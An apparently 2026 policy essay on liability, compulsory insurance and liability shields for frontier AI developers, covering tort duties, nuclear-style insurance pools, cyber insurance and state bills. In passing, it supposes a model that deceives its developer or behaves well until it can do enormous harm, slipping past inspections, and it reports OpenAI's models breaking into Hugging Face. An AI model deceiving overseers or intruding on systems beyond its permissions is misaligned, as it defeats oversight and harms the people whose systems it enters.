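| What the developer failed to do | Consequence if it wrongfully caused harm |
| --- | --- |
| Find and disclose the harmful incident, or take reasonable steps to | Extra damages, payable to the victim or the government |
| Employ competent, independent experts to look for risks of that kind | Extra damages, payable to the victim or the government |
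| Employ such experts, where the harm was catastrophic | Officers and directors must pay compensation themselves |
| Use a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented a catastrophe | Penalties or extra damages for the company, and personal liability for its officers and directors |

The first two would make it more expensive not to look for problems. They would work best for ordinary injuries, because a developer that has already lost everything can't pay extra damages. Personal liability could still change the decision to release, because executives would risk their own fortunes, though those fortunes would compensate only a tiny fraction of the victims. For this to work, the statute would have to stop companies from insuring or reimbursing their executives. The fourth option would give developers a reason to copy each other's best precautions, but it would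 do nothing about dangers that no developer had yet learned to prevent.

Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would be enough. In the abstract of a June 2026 draft, which The ALI Adviser published, he called tort law "actively perverse" in some respects. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their models' risks, and to let officials or independent experts check that they do so properly.

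He has changed his mind. In September 2024, only four months after the article with van der Merwe and Anderljung, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged and nobody understood AI safety well. He now says that AI safety is still poorly understood but the capabilities are emerging. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In June 2026 it reported that one of its models could do so.

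The poor understanding still supports Weil's objection that regulators don't know what rules to write, but the objection is weaker against rules that require investigation. An official can require a developer to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and to report the result, without knowing how to make the model safe. Ramakrishnan and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in 2025 that gathering such information might be a regulator's most important task for now. In the example with three safety regimes, however, a test report alone would not make the $5 billion developer spend $200 million. The regulator would also need the power to delay or forbid a release.

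The United States may not get such a regulator soon. In mid-2025 Congress considered but did not adopt a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, warned that such proposals could replace emerging forms of accountability with a regulatory vacuum. If Congress blocked state rules without writing its own, Ramakrishnan's position would lose the safety regulation he now considers urgent.

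Checking developers' work also requires people who are independent of them. Several employees of METR, perhaps the leading independent evaluator of AI models, used to work for the developers whose models it tests. Ramakrishnan notes that such organisations depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to the models, which gives evaluators a strong reason not to offend those companies. A law could guarantee evaluators access and bar them from owning shares in the companies they inspect, but it could not quickly create a large supply of experts who had never worked for a developer and did not hope to.

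## The case for compulsory insurance and a state backstop

Supporters of compulsory insurance would forbid developers to release powerful models without enough cover, much as most states forbid people to drive uninsured cars. An insurer that would have to pay for an AI disaster has a financial reason to check the quality of a developer's safety work, so supporters hope that insurers would do some of the independent inspection that American law does not yet require.

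### How insurance could restore deterrence

Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $20 billion. It could halve that chance by spending $30 million a year on security. The precaution would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, so society would gain from it. But the developer can lose only its $1 billion, so under strict liability without insurance, the precaution saves it just $5 million a year in expected losses. It therefore has no financial reason to spend the $30 million.

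Now suppose the law makes the developer insure the whole $20 billion. An insurer that charges only enough to cover its expected claims will charge $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. The developer now saves $100 million in premiums by spending $30 million on the precaution.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and the developer saves nothing by being careful. The developer would have had a slightly stronger incentive to be careful with no insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. Weil would reduce it by having the insurer pay only after the developer's own assets had run out, so that the developer still had its first $1 billion at stake.

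Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Insurers can adjust premiums to the risk, make a policyholder pay the first part of any loss, inspect its work, and refuse cover unless it follows particular safety practices. They can also reject a claim if the policyholder broke the policy's terms. Some insurers pay for safety research or lobby for stricter regulation, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. An insurer that covers several companies learns from all their accidents and can warn one about a fault it has found at another.

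None of this happens unless somebody can sue the policyholder. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) made this point in response to a California working group's draft report, which had suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. Liability insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay. In the market collapse, most investors have no claim against the developer, so an insurer could ignore their losses when setting the premium.

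### Trout's nuclear model

In 2024 Trout proposed copying the rules for nuclear power. His plan covers "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might identify them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, or the use of a CBRN weapon. The developer would be strictly liable for these events, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to carry insurance.

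Making one company liable simplifies the lawsuit. If the biological attacker had reached the model through another firm's app, the families would not have to work out which company had been careless. Insurers could also offer the liable company more cover, because they would know that the disaster could produce claims under only that company's policy. But the app's owner would no longer have to worry about liability for its own carelessness. Trout thinks this matters less as models become more autonomous, because the businesses that use them have less control over what they do. His rule would be harder to apply to an open-weight model that several strangers had modified, since a court would first have to decide who its developer was.

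The cap is meant to keep premiums affordable. Trout argued that it need not weaken deterrence if lawmakers set it well above what a developer could pay. He suggested that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would not make developers more careful and would only reduce how much AI they produced.

Compulsory cover would also help with companies' overconfidence. In the earlier example of five equally dangerous models, only the company that most underestimated the risk went ahead. An insurer that estimated the risk correctly would charge that company about $100 million to cover a release worth $50 million, so the company would not go ahead. Insurers can be overconfident too, and the one that most underestimates the risk will offer the lowest price. Trout points out that insurers usually charge extra when a risk is uncertain, probably to protect themselves from underestimating it.

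His evidence that insurers would act like regulators comes mostly from nuclear power. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the industry's liability cover. It sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. Because it has no competitors, no rival can copy its safety advice or win customers by inspecting less.

The utilities also own a mutual insurer that covers their other nuclear losses. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. When one utility's managers ignored warnings, the institute sent the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

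It is hard to tell how much insurers have contributed to the nuclear industry's safety record, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every American reactor and keeps its own inspectors at the plants. AI insurers would have no such regulator to rely on.

### The Price-Anderson Act, layer by layer

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover a serious reactor accident in full. They offered $60 million per plant, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Since then the reactor owners have taken over the government's share. Congress has extended the act to 2065, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

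The table uses the amounts that the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, gives for the 95 reactors now covered.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site insurance | Private insurers, in return for yearly premiums from the plant's owner | $500 million per site |
| Charge after an accident | The owners of all 95 reactors | Up to $158.0 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
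| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5 percent more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Losses above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The $500 million covers a whole site, regardless of how many reactors it has. The act requires owners to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, so this layer has grown with the market. Owners pay nothing into the next layer until an accident uses up the site insurance. They then split the remaining damages equally, up to the limit, but no owner pays more than about $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. Victims of the worst accidents could therefore wait more than six years for the last of the money.

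In return for the cap, the owners take on all the liability that courts assign for nuclear damage to the public. If the government finds a release of radiation severe enough, they must also give up most of their legal defences (Congressional Research Service, 2018), which results in something close to strict liability. The government decided that the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was not severe enough. A law on Critical AI Occurrences would produce similar disputes about which disasters qualified.

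If damages exceed the cap, the act commits Congress to review the accident and do whatever it finds necessary to compensate the victims fully and promptly, but no victim could force Congress to spend anything. Losses that large are realistic, since compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has already cost several times the American cap. The $20 billion claim in the biological attack would also exceed the cap.

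When owners are charged after an accident, the owner of the reactor that melted down pays no more per reactor than the owner of a perfectly safe one. This weakens each owner's reason to keep its own plant safe, although an owner whose reactor melts down still loses the plant. But the charge also gives every owner a financial reason to monitor the others' safety.

AI has far fewer companies than nuclear power to share the cost. If five developers split the same $15 billion equally, each would owe $3 billion, which the richest could pay easily and a small one could not pay at all. AI developers would also find it harder to inspect each other, because they compete for the same customers and researchers. For most of the nuclear industry's history, American utilities sold power in separate regions and had few secrets to protect from one another.

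### Would the leading developers be judgment-proof?

In 2024, Trout's first reason for compulsory insurance was developers' inability to pay. He tested that assumption in the 2025 paper and was surprised to find it weak for the biggest companies.

He first asked how much insurance a single company can buy. The largest policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, were worth a few billion dollars each, and a company with several of them might have as much as $20 billion in cover. He then asked which developers could pay a $20 billion judgment themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. He wasn't sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money if the disaster didn't frighten investors away.

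Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on June 30, 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined*. In November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from its first public share sale and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to companies including Google and Nvidia. The total is almost $250 billion, before fees and not counting what Anthropic has earned or spent since June. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027 and has not published comparable accounts.

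These figures undermine part of the 2024 plan. A $200 billion cap was supposed to be well above what any developer could pay, but Anthropic now has more than that in cash. The cap would reduce the amount a company this rich stood to lose, and a cap the size of Price-Anderson's would reduce that amount by more than nine-tenths.

But victims might not get all of that cash. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, calculated that Anthropic's contracts for computing power and other infrastructure could cost up to $807 billion. The company can cancel some of them, but must pay for others whether or not it uses the computers. If a disaster drove away its customers, its suppliers would also make claims on the cash.

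Suppose a developer has $250 billion left, owes victims $100 billion, and owes suppliers $300 billion for broken contracts. If a bankruptcy court treats them all equally, each creditor gets 62.5 cents on the dollar. The victims collect $62.5 billion, even though the developer had more than twice the cash needed to pay them in full. Compulsory insurance would help because a law could reserve the insurance money for victims.

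Insurance otherwise makes little difference to what a rich developer can pay. If a developer has $250 billion, a $20 billion policy raises the amount available by 8 percent, to $270 billion. The same policy raises it from $1 billion to $21 billion for a developer with $1 billion. Compulsory cover also has its best record so far among small firms, such as oil and gas producers in Texas.

Trout therefore looks for other reasons why large developers might take too little care. Safety research is expensive, and competitors can use much of the results. Executives who believe that the first company to build superhuman AI will decide humanity's future have a strong reason to hurry. An AI accident as notorious as Three Mile Island would hurt every developer's reputation, but the company taking the risk would bear only part of that damage. He also expects the founders of young companies to be unusually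 optimistic.

He expects insurers to do the most good in catastrophes that hurt people who never bought the product, where these pressures are strongest and customers do the least to discipline companies. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

That is only an intuition, but if it is right, it also counts against relying on premiums. An insurer that put the chance of a $20 billion claim at one in a thousand each year would charge about $20 million, plus its costs and profit. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion from April to June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A discount on a $20 million premium would hardly persuade it to delay a profitable model. An insurer could force a delay by refusing to cover the model, if the law prohibited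 releasing it uninsured. Compulsory insurance would then work much like a licensing system, with insurers deciding who got a licence.

Trout wants a purpose-built mandate that would require a few large developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through one specialised mutual. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that it owned itself, because such an insurer would have no more reason to be strict than its owner did. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, though it did not fund the paper. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist, makes a similar argument for general readers.

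### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

So far many insurers have moved away from covering AI risks. According to *The coverage gap* (aicentral), three insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, sought state approval to leave AI out of the ordinary liability cover they sell to companies. The exclusion that WR Berkley drafted would apply to any use of AI, even if AI were only one part of a product. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

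In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard policy language for most American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages.

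Insurers that have filed AI exclusions may not have started using them. Most existing policies still neither mention AI nor exclude it, and courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour. In October 2026 the insurance broker Marsh told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a step backwards, and said it would advise clients to take their business elsewhere.

These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but older limits matter more for extreme harms. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A policy also limits what the insurer will pay for a single mistake, however many people sue over it.

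Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but for small amounts. Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which is enough for five deaths at the regulators' figure per death. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody offers it. In October 2025 Semafor reported that OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though the exact figure was disputed. $300 million is 1.5 percent of the $20 billion claim in the biological attack.

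The new policies can also have large gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover a model only if the customer has listed it and uses it for the listed purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. Those exclusions could apply to almost any frontier model, since even the developers can't fully explain how their models work.

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He was more worried about a fault in a widely used model that could lead to thousands of claims at once.

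Anthropic warned investors about the same shortage. In a securities filing quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company acknowledged that its insurance may not cover all its liability for misuse of its models or for the models' own behaviour. It added that after a catastrophe, even the insurance industry as a whole might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover such liability. Companies list even unlikely dangers in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But it is consistent with what brokers and insurers say about the market.

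A law that required $20 billion of cover immediately would therefore stop releases by any developer that had to buy it from a private insurer. Some people might welcome that as a pause on AI development, but it would not work as insurance. Demand created by a mandate could attract more insurers over time, as it did in nuclear power. Site insurance there took more than sixty years to grow from $60 million to $500 million, and the increase is smaller after inflation.

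### The warning from cyber insurance

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would find out which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurance did little to make computer systems safer.

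Insurers had poor data on cyberattacks because companies had no duty to report most of them and had good reasons to hide them. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a bad guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, insurers were surprised by a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand money, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

Cyber insurers also struggled to judge how secure a customer was. Most relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. They based premiums mainly on a customer's revenue and industry. A company that improved its security might pay the same premium as before, just as an AI developer might if its insurer can't see its precautions.

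Cyber insurance may have made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. After a breach, insurers often supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation, and some of those lawyers didn't want anyone to record which defences had been in place, in case a plaintiff obtained the report. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff predict that AI insurers will similarly help developers avoid liability without making their models much safer. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. For most other AI risks, they would rely on regulation, beginning with compulsory reporting and testing.

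Cyber insurers had some success. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits them with helping to spread multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. But that precaution was cheap and well understood, and insurers could demand it from almost any customer, whereas nobody has a comparable fix for a model that can help make a pathogen.

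Whether the comparison carries over to frontier AI depends on which features of the cyber market caused its problems.

| | Cyber insurance | Nuclear liability insurance | Catastrophe cover for frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policyholders | Many companies of every kind | The owners of 95 reactors | A handful of developers |
| Insurers | Many competitors | One pool | Under Trout's plan, one mutual |
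| Past claims | Incomplete and soon out of date | Very few | Almost none |
| Deliberate attackers | Nearly always | Possible | In some cases |
| Pace of technical change | Fast | Slow | Very fast |
| Government inspection | Limited | Constant | Little so far |

The number and size of the policies affect whether inspections are worth paying for. Suppose a cyber policy covers up to $10 million and has a 1 percent chance each year of paying out in full. The insurer's expected claims are $100,000, so a $150,000 technical inspection would cost more than it could save. For a $20 billion AI policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a full payout, expected claims are $20 million, and a $5 million inspection is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than a quarter. A sole insurer also can't lose customers to a more lenient competitor. Schwarcz and Wolff identify the risk of losing customers this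 way as one reason cyber insurers kept using questionnaires.

Trout's narrow mandate could therefore avoid some of the problems that weakened cyber insurance. Requiring every business that uses AI to buy insurance, with many insurers competing on price, would probably repeat them.

An insurer that can afford an inspection still needs to know what to look for. A nuclear engineer examining a valve has decades of experience of how valves fail. An AI inspector would look for signs that a new model could help a terrorist or deceive its developer, and the inspection methods may be out of date by the next release. Insurers would also have to draw inspectors from the same small group of experts that regulators need. Inspecting AI therefore looks more like assessing cybersecurity than inspecting a nuclear plant, and may be harder than either. A monopoly insurer could at least require developers to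 report every dangerous failure, which would slowly build the record of failures that cyber insurers lacked.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, raises a different objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Many victims already have health or other insurance. Greater liability makes businesses buy cover for the same injuries, and the public pays for it through higher prices. If stricter liability prevents only a few accidents, people could end up worse off. This is a serious objection for ordinary AI injuries, but it has less force against a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophes, because the relatives of a dead person seldom have insurance worth close to $10 million.

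### Losses beyond any policy

Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A model that gave no useful help with weapons might need little cover, while one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would need a great deal. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, write that policymakers might require developers to carry insurance or otherwise show that they could pay damages "commensurate with the potential harms".

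This rule would concentrate the burden on the models most likely to cause extreme harm. It would also give developers another reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would raise their premiums. To prevent that, an independent party would have to choose and run the tests.

If developers can prove their ability to pay without buying insurance, one with $250 billion could set aside $20 billion instead. Victims would be just as well protected, but no insurer would inspect the model. Trout's ban on pure captives is meant to prevent something very similar. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether they mainly want money for victims or outside inspection.

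For sufficiently dangerous systems, the rule would require more insurance than is available. The government could then provide the rest, as it did for reactors in 1957, and some in the industry have already asked for federal support. A free guarantee would weaken deterrence, because developers would have less to lose. Since 2002 the federal government has shared insurers' terrorism losses without charging them an upfront premium. That is easier to justify because the owner of an office tower does little to cause an attack on it, whereas a developer chooses what to release.

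Trout would instead have the government charge developers premiums based on the risk, even for disasters that would leave nobody to compensate. He acknowledges that the premium for those disasters would really be a tax, and he would spend the money on safety. Weil rejected a similar tax because nobody can reliably measure a model's danger before release. A rough premium might still be better than no premium, provided officials could raise it when tests revealed a new danger.

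Private insurers could not cover the largest losses, even together. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and that capital supports every policy they sell. The $10 trillion loss from a million deaths would be about nine times as large. Weil would address harm on this scale by imposing punitive damages after smaller incidents.

An insurer also has its own version of the judgment-proof problem, because it has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. If that limit were $20 billion, it would focus its inspections on whatever was most likely to cause a $20 billion claim.

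Trout expects those inspections to reduce the larger risks too, to the extent that they share causes with the smaller ones. Better security for a model's weights, for example, would make them harder for a terrorist to steal, whether he planned to use them to kill 2,000 people or a million. The overlap would be smallest for a model that behaved well until it could do enormous harm, because it might pass every inspection its insurer knew how to carry out.

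## The case for limiting liability in return for safety duties

The Price-Anderson Act limits what reactor owners can owe for an accident, and in return they must carry insurance. Some people propose a different exchange for AI developers, who would accept safety duties in return for a liability shield, meaning protection from some lawsuits. The idea has serious defenders, but the best-known attempt to enact it, Illinois's SB 3444, required very little of developers.

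### Why a shield might make AI safer

Defenders of liability limits doubt that juries can set good technical standards. In the 1970s a New Jersey police officer lost the use of his limbs when his car slid off a wet road into a steel pole. His lawyers argued that a stiffer car body would have protected him, and Chrysler, the manufacturer, answered that one that crumples is safer in most other crashes. The jury awarded him about $2 million. In *Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980) a federal appeals court upheld the award but complained that the next jury might find a stiffer car defective.

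A developer faces a similar conflict when it decides what a model should refuse. In a trial over the biological attack, the jury would hear from families whose relatives died because the model answered a question, but not from researchers whose questions to the model led to a treatment.

Having fifty state court systems makes liability harder to predict. A developer usually releases the same model across the country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for all. Suppose each state's courts have an independent 2 percent chance of ruling this year that a developer was negligent to offer a useful feature. The chance of at least one such ruling is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Real rulings aren't independent, because judges read each other's opinions, but a developer could still reasonably withdraw a feature that most states would have accepted.

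A liability shield could also encourage safety testing. Ramakrishnan expects developers to avoid looking for dangers because the results may help a plaintiff. A developer would have a reason to allow outside testing if doing so protected it from lawsuits.

Suppose the developer in the biological attack can pay any judgment. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of an attack that causes $20 billion in damages. Monitoring customers closely would halve that chance and cost $50 million a year. Suppose also that juries are so unpredictable that the families would win 40 percent of the time whether or not the developer had monitored its customers.

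| Legal rule | Developer's choice | Yearly chance of an attack | Developer's expected yearly cost | Families' expected yearly compensation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary negligence | No monitoring | 1% | $80 million | $80 million |
| Ordinary negligence | Monitoring | 0.5% | $90 million | $40 million |
| Full protection for developers that monitor | Monitoring | 0.5% | $50 million | Nothing |

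Under ordinary negligence law, the developer skips the monitoring because doing so saves $10 million. If the law shields developers from liability when they monitor their customers, the developer pays for the monitoring and the attack becomes half as likely. But if the attack still happens, the victims' families get no compensation.

The shield improves safety in this example only because juries are bad at recognising when a developer has taken care. If monitoring cut the families' chance of winning below 30 percent, the developer would pay for it even without the shield.

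### Ball's private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary. A private body would check that a participating developer met a heightened standard of care, and in return the developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply in full.

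Ball expects a single government regulator to adapt too slowly. He would let several private certifiers compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. They would examine each developer as a whole company, including the models it uses only internally, because developers change their models almost weekly and any legal definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. The certifiers could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

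In his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, Ball has also criticised how far American courts have expanded product liability since the 1960s. But his plan depends on some liability, because a developer will accept costly inspections only if it fears lawsuits more. In a state that follows the fertiliser cases, a court might dismiss claims over customer misuse even if the developer were uncertified, so certification would be worth little there. Stricter liability for uncertified developers would make certification more attractive.

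The plan would make it hard for the families in the biological attack to recover damages. The attacker was a customer, so a certified developer would be protected from liability, and the attacker has no money. That protection would not apply to the market collapse, because nobody misused anything, but the economic-loss rule would still defeat most of the investors' claims.

Competition between certifiers could also lead them to lower their standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to securities that later collapsed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they would depend on officials noticing that a certifier was lax, which is difficult when the disaster it should prevent has never happened.

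California considered a similar scheme in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with support from Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow. As introduced, the bill would have let private organisations designated by the attorney general certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. This defence was broader than the protection Ball proposes, which covers only customer misuse. A milder version could treat certification as evidence of reasonable care and let victims rebut it. SB 813 stalled in the state Senate that year, and SB 53, which did become law, contains no liability shield.

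Connecticut's legislature has since passed a voluntary pilot programme for independent organisations that assess AI systems, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

### The rise and fall of Illinois SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. It covered companies that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing power. A developer that had met two conditions would not be liable for extreme harm, as defined in the bill, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

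First, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model. The protocol had to include a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, risk thresholds, cybersecurity and monitoring. It also had to explain whether and how outsiders would assess the risks, so a developer could comply by stating that no outsiders would. Second, the developer had to publish a report at release summarising its test results and what it had done about the risks it found. It could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents.

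The bill as filed with the Illinois General Assembly offered several ways around these conditions. A developer did not need new documents for a model if it foresaw no material difference in abilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety code for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Complying with another state's substantially similar law was also enough.

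OpenAI testified in support of the bill, which Cunningham described as the company's initiative. According to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and told CBS News that it wanted to work with Cunningham on changes that would combine transparency with real accountability.

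Anthropic testified for a rival bill, SB 3261, which according to Cutinello applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and chatbot companies with at least $25 million. They would have had to publish safety and child protection plans, pay for independent audits and report serious incidents. Munis adds that developers would have been liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The bill did not create a similar claim for the victims of a catastrophe.

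In May OpenAI changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards and had been silent about the shield. But supporting the bill is hard to separate from supporting the shield, which was the main thing the bill did. Publishing safety documents was only a condition for protection, so a developer that published nothing would have faced no penalty.

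Neither bill reached a vote. The Senate extended the deadline for SB 3444 four times before sending the bill back to committee in May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's bill history (*SB3444*, 2026). It will lapse in January 2027, when the legislature's term ends, unless senators revive it. SB 3261's main ideas moved into SB 315, which Transformer describes as the same proposal under a new number. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 as it went through the legislature, according to the Daily Herald, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

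SB 315 will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It does not shield developers from liability, but it gives victims no new claim either. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that amendments made at the request of Anthropic and several others included a statement that the bill creates no civil liability. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation (Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). As in California, victims would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

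### A shield for the worst harms only

Laws that limit liability for disasters usually make the company pay the first part of the loss. If the harm is h and the limit is C, the most a liable company owes is

min(h, C)

so the payment rises with the harm until it reaches the limit. SB 3444 did the opposite. For property damage, a careless developer whose model committed what would be a crime by a human would have owed

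h if h is less than $1 billion, and nothing if h is $1 billion or more

A developer could therefore owe $999 million for causing $999 million of damage, but nothing for causing $20 billion of damage. Under a $1 billion liability cap, it would still owe $1 billion for the larger disaster.

This would weaken the incentives both to prevent an accident and to contain one. If a model had already injured 95 people, five more injuries would eliminate the developer's liability for carelessness. The developer would lose the shield if it deliberately let the harm grow, but not if it had merely spent too little on emergency planning.

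The federal government handled a similar problem with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology, such as scanners, if their product fails during an attack. The Department of Homeland Security reviews each product and sets the amount of insurance the seller must carry, which is also the limit on the seller's liability. Like Price-Anderson, the act protects companies from ruinous claims but keeps some money available for victims, whereas SB 3444 required no insurance and created no fund.

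Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter when its activities are highly dangerous, a standard called strict liability. SB 3444, by contrast, would have excused developers even if they were careless.

There is still a reasonable argument for some limit on liability for extreme harms. Claims for these harms are the most likely to bankrupt a developer, and insurers can't price a policy that has no upper limit. A developer that can't pay its judgments would also leave many victims uncompensated whatever the law said, so they would lose less than it seems by giving up their claims. But these reasons only support a limit near what the developer and its insurers can pay, because a lower one would deprive victims of money they could have received.

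### Was a published plan a fair price?

Weil called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. The customer monitoring example shows why the requirement matters. Suppose writing and publishing the safety documents costs $1 million, and the families have a 5 percent chance of proving that a developer that did no monitoring was reckless. The developer's expected cost falls from $80 million to $11 million a year. Monitoring would raise that to at least $51 million, so the developer doesn't do it. The attack remains as likely as before, and the families' expected compensation falls from $80 million to $10 million.

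A developer could promise monitoring in its protocol, but the bill required it to follow the protocol only before the model's release. Read literally, the bill would have let a developer keep its liability shield even if it stopped monitoring a month after release. In the biological attack, the man spent four months questioning a model that was already on sale.

Many developers would also have given up nothing in exchange. California's SB 53 already required the largest ones to publish such documents. If a court considered that law substantially similar, SB 3444 would have rewarded them for meeting existing obligations.

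The Illinois shield would also have protected a developer only in cases governed by Illinois law. Families in Ohio could still have asked an Ohio court to apply Ohio law, and the developer would still have had to prepare for the strictest state. OpenAI wants states to pass matching safety laws that add up to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. States could match their liability rules too, but only Congress could impose a uniform limit on all of them.

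A fairer exchange would require precautions that developers don't already have to take, let an independent body check those precautions before and after release, and leave victims with some source of compensation. Ball's proposal offers the first two but not the third, and SB 3444 offered none.

The events in Illinois also weaken the case for offering a liability shield as an inducement. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed compulsory audits without protection from lawsuits in return. In August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A legislature that can require audits doesn't need to offer developers a shield to get their consent. The inducement is more useful in Congress, because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI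 regulation, or for precautions that officials don't yet know how to write into a rule.

### Bills that would make suing easier

Several members of Congress want more liability for developers.

| Proposal | Who could sue whom | Standard | Stage reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act | People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer | Product liability, including unsafe design and inadequate warnings | Introduced in September 2025 |
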